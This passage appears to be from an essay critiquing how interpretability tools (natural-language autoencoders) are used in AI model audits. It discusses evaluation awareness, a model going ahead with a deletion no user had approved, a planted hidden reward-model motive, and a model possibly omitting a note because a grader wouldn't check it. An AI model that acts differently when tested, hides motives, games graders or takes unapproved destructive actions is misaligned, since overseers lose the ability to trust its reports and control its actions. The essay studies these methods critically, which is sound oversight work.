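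The descriptions of the notes for later sessions may just restate the text in more alarming words, since a note that carries information from one session to the next does preserve some of the model's work. Anthropic points out that the descriptions were detached and in the third person, and expressed no wish to survive. It doesn't regard the behaviour as concerning in itself.

The blocked deletion is the hardest case to interpret. A judge checking the description against the transcript would mark it false, because the user had approved nothing. Anthropic takes the description as a sign that the model believed it had approval. But the verbalizer may have learned that approval usually comes before a deletion and added it here. Researchers could test this by running the NLA on similar transcripts in which the model asks for permission and waits. If those descriptions also mention approval, the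 original one reveals little about why the model went ahead.

The card doesn't describe a comparison of that kind, or one with an investigator that had only the transcript. Both would matter because the procedure selects for striking results. The agent started with suspicious transcripts, was told to find discrepancies, and could choose among many descriptions. If one description in 2,000 wrongly mentions a grader, and the errors are independent, an agent that reads 2,000 descriptions has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Human reviewers can remove implausible examples, but a false description that fits the transcript will look plausible. Anthropic's summary of the card nevertheless lists "unverbalized grader awareness" among the things its analyses detected.

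More recent cards also quantify such readings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect an internal state to a concrete choice. For evaluation awareness, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

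This standard is stricter than the any-of-50 rule in one respect, because a passing mention of a benchmark should not be enough. It also involves a stronger claim, that awareness shaped what the model did. A judge's explanation of how a description relates to a choice may be plausible but wrong. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Such an estimate would need an intervention, such as steering against awareness and counting how many choices change.

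Outside evaluators have not filled this gap for Opus 5.5. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, evaluated the model's effect on AI research before release but did not assess its alignment.

### Generating hypotheses and establishing findings

There is a good case for using NLAs as a source of hypotheses. An auditor often starts with a strange transcript and only a vague idea of what went wrong. Reading descriptions that restate the text takes some time, but one that suggests a new explanation can save days. The source of a hypothesis doesn't matter if the auditor then tests it by other means, as with the champagne edit and the attribution graph. An NLA also works without a question, so its descriptions can include something nobody thought to ask about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't imagine what question would have led them to the model's apparent fixation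 on Russian.

In a safety audit, even a low success rate can be useful. Anthropic reports that agents auditing the model with the hidden reward-model motive found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had an NLA but no training data, compared with under 3% for agents without an NLA. The Decoder reports that descriptions are accurate about 64% of the time on general topics and 24% on specific quotations or numbers, which fits Anthropic's advice to read them for themes.

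A capable model that reads only the transcript can also propose hypotheses, using far less compute. The NLA for Opus 4.6 writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to describe every position in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Auditors must choose which parts to describe, and they will naturally choose those that already seem suspicious. In one case, Opus 4.6 kept giving the answer 48 although its calculations kept producing 24. Before they ran the NLA, the researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers.

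The case against treating descriptions as findings is strongest for claims about suspicion and intent, because there is no independent record to check them against. If auditors require less support for that reason, the least certain claims will get the weakest checks. The models involved also share assumptions. For Opus 5, the investigator and the model that grouped its results were both versions of Claude, as was the verbalizer if Anthropic followed its published method, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

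Auditors can mistake an ordinary error for concealment if a description is false, or fail to notice that a model recognises when it is being tested if a description is missing. Either mistake can affect the decision about whether to release the model.

Auditors can still test predictions from some claims about motive without an NLA. If Opus 5 left out the note in the expense audit because it thought a grader wouldn't care, then telling it that the grader checks for double counting should make it include the note more often. Telling it that an accountant will pay out the total should have less effect. If both prompts increase how often it includes the note by the same amount, the omission was probably an oversight, and the description of the model's thoughts about the grader did not explain it.
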